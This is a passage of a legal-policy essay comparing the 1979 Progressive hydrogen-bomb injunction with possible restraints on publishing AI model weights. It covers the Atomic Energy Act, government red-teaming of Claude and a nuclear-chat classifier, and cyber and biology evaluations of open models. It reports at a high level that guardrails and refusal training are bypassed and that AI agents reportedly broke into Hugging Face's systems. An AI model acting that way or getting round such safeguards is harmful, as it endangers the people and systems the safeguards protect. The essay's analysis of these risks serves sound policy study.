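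But Roberts limited the ruling to support that people gave to the groups or coordinated with them. He wrote that the Court was in no way suggesting that a ban on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech helped terrorists. The Progressive planned to print its article for American readers and was not working with a foreign government, so the article was independent speech in Roberts's sense, even though a foreign weapons program could have bought a copy.

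In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning the video app TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law affected free speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny, because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting personal data on about 170 million American users, a reason that did not depend on what anyone said in the videos. The justices gave substantial weight to the government's prediction that China might exploit the data, without requiring proof that it had done so.

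The TikTok ruling is more evidence of deference, but it would be hard to apply to a magazine article. The justices could treat data collection as separate from the content of the videos, whereas in 1979 the government objected only to the content of Morland's article. The Court also decided the case within a week of hearing argument and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

### Lawful sources and content-based laws

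Two other lines of Supreme Court decisions make Warren's opinion harder to defend. In *Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co.*, decided three months after the injunction, the Court considered newspapers that had printed the name of a juvenile defendant. It held that the state could not punish a newspaper for publishing lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public significance without a need "of the highest order".

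The Court extended this protection in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). During a teachers' pay dispute in Pennsylvania, an unknown person illegally recorded a telephone call between two union officials. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who played it on the air. A federal law let the officials sue anyone who disclosed a recording they had reason to know was illegal. The Court held, six to three, that the First Amendment protected Vopper and the others who had passed on the tape, because they had taken no part in the recording and the subject was of public concern.

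Morland was in a better position than Vopper. He relied on reading, interviews and official tours, and nobody had to break the law to give him his material. Having Restricted Data is not a crime, so he had a good argument that he obtained the information lawfully, even if the Act forbade him to share it. The government also wanted to stop his article before publication, which usually requires a stronger reason than a claim for damages afterward, which was all Vopper faced.

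Still, *Bartnicki* does not settle the matter. Two of the six justices in the majority, Breyer and O'Connor, wrote separately that they considered the ruling narrow, partly because one official on the tape had talked about blowing off people's front porches. Keeping hydrogen bombs out of other countries' hands is also about as strong an example of a need "of the highest order" as a government could offer. A court that followed *Bartnicki* would make the government prove that stopping the article served that need.

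In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court reviewed an Arizona town's sign code that let political signs be larger and stay up longer than the signs a small church used to direct people to its services. The Court held that a law that on its face singles out particular topics must pass strict scrutiny, even if officials had no hostility toward the speaker, as was the case in Gilbert.

The Atomic Energy Act's ban on disclosure seems to fit that description. It covers only certain subjects, so an official has to look at what a person said to know whether the ban applies. The government could reply that it cares about what people can build with the data, not about the topic. In *Reed* the Court said that some laws defining speech by its "function or purpose" are content-based too, though it held in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022) that not all of them are. That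 holding might help the government defend a ban on publishing computer files, but it would help less with an article that explains an idea to human readers.

Under strict scrutiny, the government could easily show a compelling interest in preventing the spread of hydrogen bombs. It would have more difficulty showing that the Act is narrowly tailored, since "all data" includes information about civilian reactors and work that private people have done on their own. Warren's injunction was much narrower, covering only the secret passages in one manuscript. A court could therefore uphold an order like his without approving the whole definition of Restricted Data. But it would have to explain why the order was necessary, and Warren took only one sentence to reject the claim that the Act covered too much speech.

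Besides passing strict scrutiny, the government would have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint, which neither *Holder* nor *TikTok* relaxed for the press.

### How scholars read the case

Some writers treat the case mainly as evidence that a statute can support a restraint. Richard Parker takes roughly this view in his entry for Middle Tennessee State University. Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for keeping dangerous AI research secret, and they note that its born-secret rule stands until Congress or the Supreme Court changes it. They are more careful about the injunction, finding "no clear precedent" that a speculative risk, even to human survival, can justify a prior restraint. No court has struck down the Act, but that doesn't show it would survive a serious challenge.

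Mark and Scher also suggest that nuclear secrecy was easier to justify because the government had direct evidence of the bomb's destructive power. This conflates the power of the bomb with the effect of the article. The bomb's power was well known in 1979, but nobody knew whether Morland's article would help another country build one. Warren granted the injunction despite that uncertainty.

Oakes thought Warren was wrong to grant the injunction. He pointed out that Warren had found only that the article "could" help a foreign country, and he argued that an injunction based on speculative harm "cannot be squared with the Pentagon Papers case". He also objected that Warren had relied on written evidence alone. Bennett (1980), in *The Broadening Of The Pentagon Papers Standard*, had already criticized courts for stretching the national security exception, calling this "an impermissible misapplication"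 in her subtitle.

Oakes had voted for The New York Times when the Pentagon Papers case reached his court in 1971, so he was not a neutral observer. But he did not insist on absolute proof. He wrote that the government had failed to show danger with "reasonable certainty", a test easier to meet than Stewart's "surely" and harder than Warren's "likelihood". Warren's findings about what the article "could" do would probably fail that test as well.

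Oakes also saw the case as a warning about how judges behave when they fear a catastrophe. He argued that if the possible disaster is as bad as nuclear war, courts that use Warren's approach "will invariably err on the side of restraining publication". Warren expected something similar, and wrote that many in the press wanted to avoid an appeal because they thought higher courts would also find the risk too great. He quoted the saying that "bad cases make bad law".

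The *Defense Distributed* majority gives this view some support, because it gave so much weight to permanent harm. The Pentagon Papers case is evidence against it. Oakes recalled that the government had predicted damage to the worldwide military balance, and the trial judge, Murray Gurfein, a former wartime intelligence officer hearing his first case, still refused the injunction. But none of those predictions came close to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Very few judges have faced a claim like that, so no one can know whether "invariably" is right.

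Oakes noticed that Warren's approach resembled an older formula that Warren had not cited. In *United States v. Dennis* (1950), Judge Learned Hand asked whether the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting speech. The Supreme Court used this formula in 1976 when it rejected the order against the press in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*. The formula would have given Warren a more respectable basis for comparing risks. Applying it would also have required him to consider how improbable the catastrophe was, which he never did.

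### Citing the case in court

A government lawyer could properly cite the decision to show that Warren read "communicates, transmits, or discloses" in the Atomic Energy Act to include publishing in a magazine, held that the Act authorized an injunction, and applied the Near exception to technical information in peacetime. The lawyer could argue that another judge should do the same, especially in a weapons-data case under the same statute. In a case about another technology, the lawyer could point to Warren's view that severe harm justifies an injunction even without a statute. But that was only an alternative ground, and Justices White and Marshall had rejected the idea in 1971.

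It would be misleading to cite the case as proof that the born-secret rule is constitutional, or that courts have approved prior restraints whenever a catastrophe is possible. The citation should also mention that the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal, so a judge can see that no higher court reviewed the ruling.

Opposing counsel would answer that Warren made a provisional ruling on disputed affidavits and lowered the Stewart test from certain harm to likely harm. They would add that by June 1979 both Warren and the government had retreated from their claims about how secret the concepts were. The government's lawyer could cite *Holder* for deference to official predictions and *Defense Distributed* for the danger of permanent harm. Opposing counsel would reply that the Court in *Holder* expressly left independent speech out of its ruling, and that the government was not the party that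 had to justify an injunction in *Defense Distributed*.

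## Does nuclear secrecy law already cover some model weights?

The Atomic Energy Act may already make some model weights secret, but no court has ruled on this, and the Energy Department does not appear to have declared any AI model Restricted Data. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post by Princeton University researchers Zhang and Henderson, makes the case for coverage. Their argument depends on the broad reading of the Act, under which privately produced nuclear data are secret from the moment they exist.

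Zhang and Henderson start with a model's outputs. They think an answer that explains how to build a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if every fact in it was public. In 1979 the government argued that Howard Morland's article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together. A chatbot can similarly combine facts from its training data when it answers a question.

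They then extend the argument to a model's weights, which they think could be born secret if members of the public can extract nuclear information from them. The secrecy would begin when training put the information there, even if the developer used only public text and had no idea that it had created a secret.

The argument about outputs fits the broad reading well, because the Act covers "all data" on the listed subjects and does not require a human author. But Zhang and Henderson overstate the risk when they see a "high chance" of liability for such outputs. Showing that an output is Restricted Data would not establish an offense by itself, because a prosecutor would also have to prove communication and the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson also rely most on Judge Warren's decision, which is not binding precedent.

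In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) agree that an advanced model might produce Restricted Data by drawing inferences from public information, even if nobody designed it for nuclear work. But they think the government is "somewhat unlikely" to use the Atomic Energy Act to license AI models unless Congress passes new legislation.

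### Do the weights contain the data?

The government's easiest case would be a model that a weapons laboratory had trained on secret reports and that could reproduce them word for word. Its weights would be a copy of the reports in another form, much like an encrypted file, and it would be odd if turning a secret document into numbers made it lawful to publish.

Models can memorize text. In a 2023 lawsuit described by Bullock and colleagues, The New York Times claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 could reproduce large parts of the newspaper's articles with minimal prompting. Even a model trained only on public text could therefore contain secrets, since the Energy Department regards a mistakenly declassified weapons report as still secret. The same applies to anything in Morland's article that the department has not declassified. A model that had memorized such a passage would contain Restricted Data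 that anyone can read in a library. If the Act covers such a model, it may cover many existing models, which would give a court another reason to doubt the broad reading.

It is harder to say what the weights contain when no document in the training data states the secret and the model works it out only when someone asks. The Argonne physicists who reviewed Morland's draft thought any competent physicist could probably deduce how the weapon functions, but nobody treated physicists, or the books they would use, as Restricted Data. Similarly, in Warren's own example, G. I. Taylor's calculation of the first bomb's power might have been secret, but the photograph he used was in Life magazine.

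A court could look at how much the user has to contribute and how reliable the model's answers are. If someone with no training in physics can ask a plain question and reliably get a correct account, the weights serve the same function as a document. If a specialist has to supply the main ideas and correct the mistakes, it makes more sense to say that the data was created during the conversation. A model that gives one correct account among twenty wrong ones gives a user very little information, unless the user can pick out the right one.

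Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" would be secret. That limit would make sense if engineers could find those weights, but a model may use many of the same weights to answer questions about stars, reactors and bombs. The government would probably have to treat either the whole file or none of it as secret.

### Does publishing weights communicate the data?

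Section 2274 covers a person who has a document, sketch, instrument or other listed item "involving or incorporating Restricted Data" and who communicates, transmits or discloses "the same". The list includes the word "model", although Congress meant a physical one in 1954. Passing on such an item can be an offense even if the person never explains the secret to anyone. This helps the government, because uploading a file is a natural example of transmitting it.

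If a model has memorized a secret report, publishing its weights would make the report about as accessible as a coded message sent with its key, because the software needed to run the weights is widely available. A developer could answer that someone who downloads the weights and never asks about weapons learns nothing, but the same is true of someone who receives a secret report and never opens it.

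The developer has a stronger argument when the model has to work out the secret. A company that sells a telescope does not disclose whatever the buyer later sees through it. "Discloses" and "communicates" both imply that one person is giving another information that already exists. "Transmits" is broader, but the government would still have to show that the file incorporated Restricted Data when the developer posted it.

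### Do a developer's own warnings count against it?

The government must also meet the Act's reason-to-believe requirement, and Zhang and Henderson think developers' public statements could help it do so. They quote an October 2024 statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said it had warned a year earlier of "real risks" from AI within two or three years, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and that these were now substantially closer. Zhang and Henderson add that once Warren had found the article harmful, he largely assumed the editors had the required state of mind.

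Anthropic's statement would be weak evidence because it predicts what AI models in general "might" do, covers cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon, and does not identify any nuclear data or anyone who will use it. The law also requires some developers to assess these risks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers nuclear risk, partly to comply with California's frontier AI law. Listing a risk because a state requires it is not an admission that the company's model will cause the harm.

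A specific warning from government scientists that a model was giving out a particular secret would be much stronger evidence, because the developer could hardly claim to have no reason for concern. Even then, the government would need to show that someone "will" use the data. This is easier to argue for published weights than for a single conversation, since foreign weapons programs can download the weights. But those programs would have to use the weapons data, not just the model's ability to write software. Bullock and colleagues expect that the government would struggle to prove this before a release, when an injunction would be most useful.

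Using general warnings as evidence would also discourage developers from publishing them, much as the government's theory in 1979 penalized editors for asking officials to check an article. A developer probably could not escape liability just by refusing to investigate an obvious danger, but a careful developer would still produce more written evidence than a careless one.

### One model, first served and then published

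Suppose a company whose staff have no security clearances trains a model on public text. When someone with no physics training asks a plain question, the model correctly describes a secret weapons concept nine times out of ten. The company has tested the model and believes the model contains no secret information.

The company first offers the model through its website, where a filter on its servers stops 95 percent of these answers. If 1,000 people each ask the question once, about 900 would get the secret without the filter and about 45 with it. On the broad reading, each of those 45 answers is Restricted Data, and the company communicates it by sending it to the user. But the company probably lacks the "reason to believe" that the law requires, since it thinks the answers are harmless and has tried to block them anyway. That could change if officials told it about the leak and it did nothing.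 A court could then order the company to improve the filter or suspend the service, and the order would work because the company controls both.

Real filters may perform worse than this one. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for attacks despite the products' guardrails. That finding would make it harder for a company to claim that it expected its filter to catch everything.

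Zhang and Henderson suggest that when a developer can stop a model from revealing nuclear secrets, the model might not be born secret, "only its outputs". The statute does not support this distinction. A secret report locked in a safe is still Restricted Data, so weights that contain a secret would have the same status on a company's server as on a public website. A filter on the model's outputs changes how much the company communicates. Merely having Restricted Data is not a crime, so the company could keep the file, but it would take a legal risk by giving a copy to a foreign partner.

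The company then publishes the weights. The filter was a separate program on its servers, so people who download the model get the filter only if the company includes it, and even then they can delete it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper that compares AI with nuclear technology, points out that users can modify models with published weights without the developer's oversight, so they can also try to train away the model's refusals. All 1,000 people can now ask without the filter, as often as they like.

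A safeguard that the public can remove should make little difference to whether the company has communicated the data. It could still matter to the company's state of mind if the company honestly believed the safeguard was very difficult to remove. But Zhang and Henderson already describe safeguards added after training as "fairly porous", so that belief may be hard to defend.

The government would still have to prove that the company had reason to believe the weights would be used to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and the company still thinks its model is harmless. Officials who had tested the model and found the secret would need to warn the company before the release and ask for an injunction at once. An injunction could keep the file off the internet, but it would do little good after the upload.

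### Government testing of AI models

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on this risk since April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), its experts first red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in one. In WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, Marina Favaro of Anthropic later said that the agency had since tested successive Claude models and sent the company feedback.

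Outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the models were. Firstpost, a news site, reported in November 2024 that Anthropic had not disclosed any findings, because of the nature of the work.

After a year of testing, the agency and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmful and harmless. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with people outside the classified program, and gave it to Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and ran hundreds of artificial prompts through it. The agency checked the results against the correct labels, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process. Using artificial prompts protected users' privacy and the agency's secrets.

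In this test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the questions about nuclear weapons and flagged no harmless ones. Overall, it was right 96.2 percent of the time. Those percentages imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 prompts in total. If the test used about 300, roughly 80 were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations about nuclear topics, or 1,000 in every 100,000, would still have about a 45 percent chance of getting all 80 right.

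The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic used it on real conversations. It flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East, and a second system, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly labeled them harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but testers who write deliberately alarming prompts may be easier to catch than someone trying to hide.

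Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the announcement to August 2025, when the classifier covered a limited amount of Claude traffic. Anthropic planned to share the method with other leading developers. The method could help a company that runs its own service, but someone who had downloaded a model could still run it without the classifier.

The government expanded its testing in 2026, although the programs it has made public do not explain when a model becomes Restricted Data:

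- In April, the Energy Department announced a testbed where utilities and researchers can attack AI models to find weaknesses. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, it is meant for companies that use AI in the energy system.
- In May, the Commerce Department's testing center agreed to examine new models from Microsoft, Google and xAI before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards.
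- By June, President Trump had signed an executive order for federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers can decline to take part, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).
- In August, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the National Security Agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary testing program.

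Unpublished guidance may exist. The commentator Leicht wrote in the newsletter *Locked Down* that the administration had refused to publish its framework for access to the most advanced models. The department could also have classified a model in secret, as it has classified private inventions. Under the broad reading, official silence would offer a developer little reassurance, because data can be secret before any official has looked at them.

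### How can a developer test for secrets it does not know?

A developer whose staff have no clearances cannot look up what is secret, so it cannot tell whether its model has produced a secret or a plausible mistake. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports tests of the model on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering and 87 harder ones that required expert knowledge. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4.5 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. But it said that its assessment was limited because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and that a full evaluation would need the Energy Department.

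Testing a model directly for secrets creates another problem. If the model outputs one, the developer has Restricted Data in its records and does not know which answer contains it. The developer can ask the Department of Energy, but an official who confirms that an answer is correct may disclose the secret by doing so. The government had the same difficulty in 1979, when its lawsuit helped confirm Morland's description. Declaring a well-known model Restricted Data could likewise encourage people who already had copies to search them for the secret.

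Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy issues and to tell developers how to test for them. They consider this most urgent for open-weight models, because a release is permanent. They also want the guidance to cover AI systems that do research on their own and could reconstruct a secret using other software. Zhang and Henderson argue that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers need a clear procedure. Large companies do have better access to officials. OpenAI, for example, agreed to provide models for use at Los Alamos and said that its researchers with security clearances would review some uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*.

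Such a procedure seems feasible, because officials could test a model in secret and tell the developer only whether it passed. Officials gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which shows that they can share some useful guidance without revealing the secrets behind it. A threshold would help less if it were too vague for developers to tell which models to submit.

Making the procedure compulsory would be harder. Bullock and colleagues describe how the Energy Department might try to do this under the present Act. It would issue a rule stating that models which fail certain safety criteria can likely produce Restricted Data, and developers would then need permits under the department's existing system for access to such data. The Atomic Energy Commission drafted a permit rule for privately produced data in the 1960s but never issued it, and a rule for AI models would be a much larger step.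 Mark and Scher point out that courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance.

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that secrecy is the right tool. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets, the government might do better to focus on later steps towards a weapon. This makes sense for nuclear weapons because, as OpenAI notes, fissile material and the equipment to make it are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide. The argument is weaker for a government that already has the material, the kind of reader Warren worried about.

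### Only nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover a model that can break into computer networks or help someone make a dangerous pathogen, unless the model also contains Restricted Data. In June 2026, the government restricted two Anthropic models over a security concern, using what the law firm Paul Weiss describes as export control directives from the Commerce Department.

Zhang and Henderson argue that federal control of nuclear information may also displace parts of state AI laws. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for certain mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons. Even if they are right, their argument would not affect the parts of such a law that cover biological and cyber risks.

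This gap is large because a model's information would probably make the most difference with other kinds of weapons. OpenAI focuses its testing on chemical and biological weapons because it thinks they have the lowest barriers to entry of any catastrophic risk. It found that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but did not think the model could meaningfully help with a nuclear one.

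## How far does the comparison between a bomb design and model weights hold?

A bomb design and a set of model weights are most alike in that nobody can take either back after publication. They differ on most of the other facts that persuaded Judge Warren. Published weights can give someone a working tool, which Howard Morland's article could not, and this strengthens the case for a restraint. But weights also have many harmless uses, nobody can simply delete the dangerous part, and foreign developers publish comparable models within months. A ban on publishing weights would therefore deprive the public of more than the 1979 injunction did, and might achieve less.

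| Fact | The 1979 article | Model weights | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps left before harm | A large industry, skilled scientists and years of work | Few for some cyberattacks, many more for a biological attack | For restraint, mainly in cyber cases |
| Worst plausible harm | Nuclear war | Depends on the model, and usually smaller in cyber cases | Against restraint in cyber cases |
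| Range of uses | Explaining one weapon and criticizing secrecy | Almost anything people do with software | Against restraint |
| Removing the danger | Delete certain passages | Withhold the whole file | Against restraint |
| Addition to what is public | Disputed by the experts | Large for a leading model, small if a similar one is already public | Depends on the model |
| Stopping other publishers | Other writers could work out the same ideas | Nobody can rebuild the exact file, but rivals can publish equivalents | Both ways |
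| Likely delay | Unknown, possibly years | Probably months | Against a long restraint |

### From publication to harm

Warren did not expect anyone to build a hydrogen bomb "in the basement". One defense affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive* listed detailed calculations and the processing of materials among the many problems left to solve.

Someone who downloads a model that can attack computer networks has much less left to do than someone who obtains a bomb design, since the model can write the code and run the attack on rented computers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of one long run through a simulated attack, at advertised prices, at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker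 Chinese model, cost $1.19.

The simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. The institute and CAISI, the U.S. Commerce Department's testing center, later ran the same exercise with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

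A real network might be harder to attack. The simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. But in October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reported on its page *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, a widely used browser. The model worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, and each attack cost roughly $1,000.

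These results show that the harm from some models is far more immediate than the harm Warren described. Many criminals already want to break into networks, and they would not need a government's budget to do it. This difference favors a restraint because it would help the government meet the immediacy requirement of the Stewart test, which Warren struggled to satisfy.

The size of the harm weakens the comparison. Warren's disparity of risk argument depended on the risk of "thermonuclear annihilation", and a computer break-in at a small company does far less harm. An attack on hospitals or power systems could kill people, but the government would have to show that the model made such an attack likely. Most victims of ordinary cybercrime can also repair at least some of the damage.

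A biological weapon might cause harm closer to the scale Warren feared, but an attacker with a computer would still have to obtain materials, handle them correctly in a laboratory, and find a way to use the result. In this respect a model that helps with biology is more like Morland's article, because it supplies knowledge and someone else must still do the physical work. Unlike the article, the model can answer follow-up questions when the work goes wrong.

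There is good evidence that models know a lot of biology. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperformed people with PhDs at writing laboratory protocols, troubleshooting experiments and answering open-ended questions, where they exceeded the institute's expert baseline by up to 60 percent. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often outperformed human experts in biology.

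It is much less certain that this knowledge lets a beginner do laboratory work they could not have done before. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, published in February 2026, with 153 novices in a biology laboratory and models from mid-2025. Their estimate was so uncertain that the models might have given no benefit or a substantial one. A court could not treat the trial as proof that the models were safe, and the government could not use it to show that harm was likely. Models have improved considerably since then, and no comparable trial with 2026 models appears to exist.

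The trial also tested only novices, whereas Warren was worried about countries that already had scientists and factories. A model might help a trained biologist in ways that a study of novices would miss, so the government would need separate evidence for each kind of user.

The government can show a short path from publishing model weights to cyberattacks, but the harm would usually fall short of the scale Judge Warren feared. Biological weapons could cause a catastrophe, though several difficult steps would remain after publication. Because a government lawyer might combine the speed of cyberattacks with the scale of biological weapons, a judge should ask for evidence that a single capability could cause harm both quickly and on that scale.

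### Cutting out the dangerous part

Warren's order was easier to defend because it covered only certain passages, and only eleven lines of those contained the basic secret. An order could not single out a similar part of a model's weights, because the model may use the same numbers to describe a virus for a medical student and for someone who wants to spread it. The skills also overlap, since a programmer who wants to repair a security flaw must first find it. An order against publishing the weights would therefore have to cover the whole file, including harmless abilities in translation, tutoring and programming.

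A model that the developer offers only through its own servers is the closest thing to an edited version. The public can still use most of its abilities, while filters block dangerous requests. A judge might reasonably see this as a narrower restriction than suppressing the model completely. But the public still loses much more than it would from a few deleted passages, because users cannot keep, study or change the model.

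A developer could also try to make the weights safe before publishing them, most simply by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A court could require such safeguards and allow the release if they lasted, but the evidence so far suggests that they often do not. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that users can bypass safeguards after a release, and UK AISI considers refusal training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

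Tests of recent models support this. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused the institute's cyber tasks, but this hardly slowed the testers. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

Both models came from Chinese developers, and according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, independent testers have found Chinese models far easier to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. The two tests therefore do not show how long a more determined developer's safeguards would last. UK AISI thinks a combination of measures in training, auditing and access could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none of them guarantees safety. The evidence supports neither a ban that assumes every safeguard must fail nor a developer's promise of lasting protection.

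### The value of publishing weights

Warren saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Informing that debate was the only benefit he had to consider, because the deleted passages had no everyday use. Published model weights have many everyday uses, and a court would have to count the loss of those uses against a ban.

Some of these benefits are practical. With the weights, a hospital or law firm can run a model on its own machines without sending private data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to a special task and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. An article in Just Security points out that most governments, universities and startups will never have the money to build a leading model, but can adapt an open one to local languages and laws. A writer in Tech Policy Press says open models also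 promote competition and calls a ban on them "a terrible idea", but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

Security is a more contested benefit of open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The example shows that defenders can make good use of open weights, but one technology company's experience is weak evidence of how a hospital would manage.

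Publishing weights lets outsiders check official claims, which is the benefit closest to Morland's argument. He wanted citizens to be able to test what the government said about nuclear secrecy. Similarly, outside researchers may need a model's weights to check a company's or government's claim that the model is too dangerous to publish or perfectly safe to use. Some safety research, including part of UK AISI's work, is impossible without the weights. The government could answer that selected researchers can study the weights under a confidentiality agreement. But the defendants' experts in 1979 had to accept similar conditions, and the Justice Department decided which of them got clearance.

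Because of these benefits, a ban on weights would do more harm than the deletions Warren ordered, but the First Amendment does not necessarily protect each benefit. Private data storage and low prices are good reasons to want a tool, but they do not show that publishing it is speech, and courts have yet to settle that question for software of this kind. Research and public criticism fit more easily within the First Amendment's protection.

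### What does a new release add?

In 1979 the government argued that a court should compare the practical effect of Morland's article with that of earlier disclosures, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin accepted this approach.

The danger added by releasing a model's weights likewise depends on what people can already download. Another release adds little danger if an equally capable model that will help with the same requests is already available, but it may add a great deal if the new model can do something that no open model can. A judge cannot determine which is the case from a test of the new model alone.

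Closed models matter less to this comparison than they may seem to, even when the public can use them, because their developers filter requests and ban users. An attacker may therefore get more help from a weaker open model than from a stronger closed one that refuses. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American closed models with their safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on.

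Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. A four-month gap means that the best open model scores about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier. The gap is a rough guide to how long a capability stays out of public hands if the leading developers do not publish their weights.

UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave GLM-5.2 and other models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones requiring ten years of experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

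Other measurements are similar. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

| Who measured it | Open models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
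| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | The most capable open models since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI based its July estimate on only two open models and warned against applying it to other abilities, so the estimate cannot settle a case about biology. The institute had fewer long simulations than short tasks, and considered the simulations weaker evidence. It also probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

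The biggest limit is that the gap is based on past models. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen, and it did not claim that open models would repeat them on the same schedule. By July, open models had not repeated them. UK AISI and CAISI asked models to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, letting an attacker run any code, while the strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

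A court should therefore distinguish between releasing a model comparable to those already public and releasing one that is far more capable. In August 2026, a ban on publishing another model like GLM-5.2 would have kept almost nothing secret, because GLM-5.2 was already public. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights of the stronger Kimi K3. Publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview would have released capabilities that no open model came close to matching in those tests.

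Small differences between models can also matter to an attacker, because a modest improvement may allow a model to finish an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on the test with 41 flaws, not far above GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it completed the simulated company attack once, while GLM-5.2 reached only step 11 of 32 on average.

### Whom can a court stop?

Warren's restraining order bound the magazine, its editors and Morland, along with their employees and agents, but not Charles Hansen or the newspaper that printed his letter. A defense witness had predicted in a March affidavit that another reporter would uncover the same information within a short time.

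A court restricting weights would have an advantage that Warren lacked, because nobody can recreate the exact weights of a leading model from public sources, whereas a reporter could rediscover Morland's ideas in a library. Training an equivalent model takes enormous computing power and a skilled team. If the developer has kept the weights secure, an order against that company alone could keep them out of circulation for as long as the order lasts.

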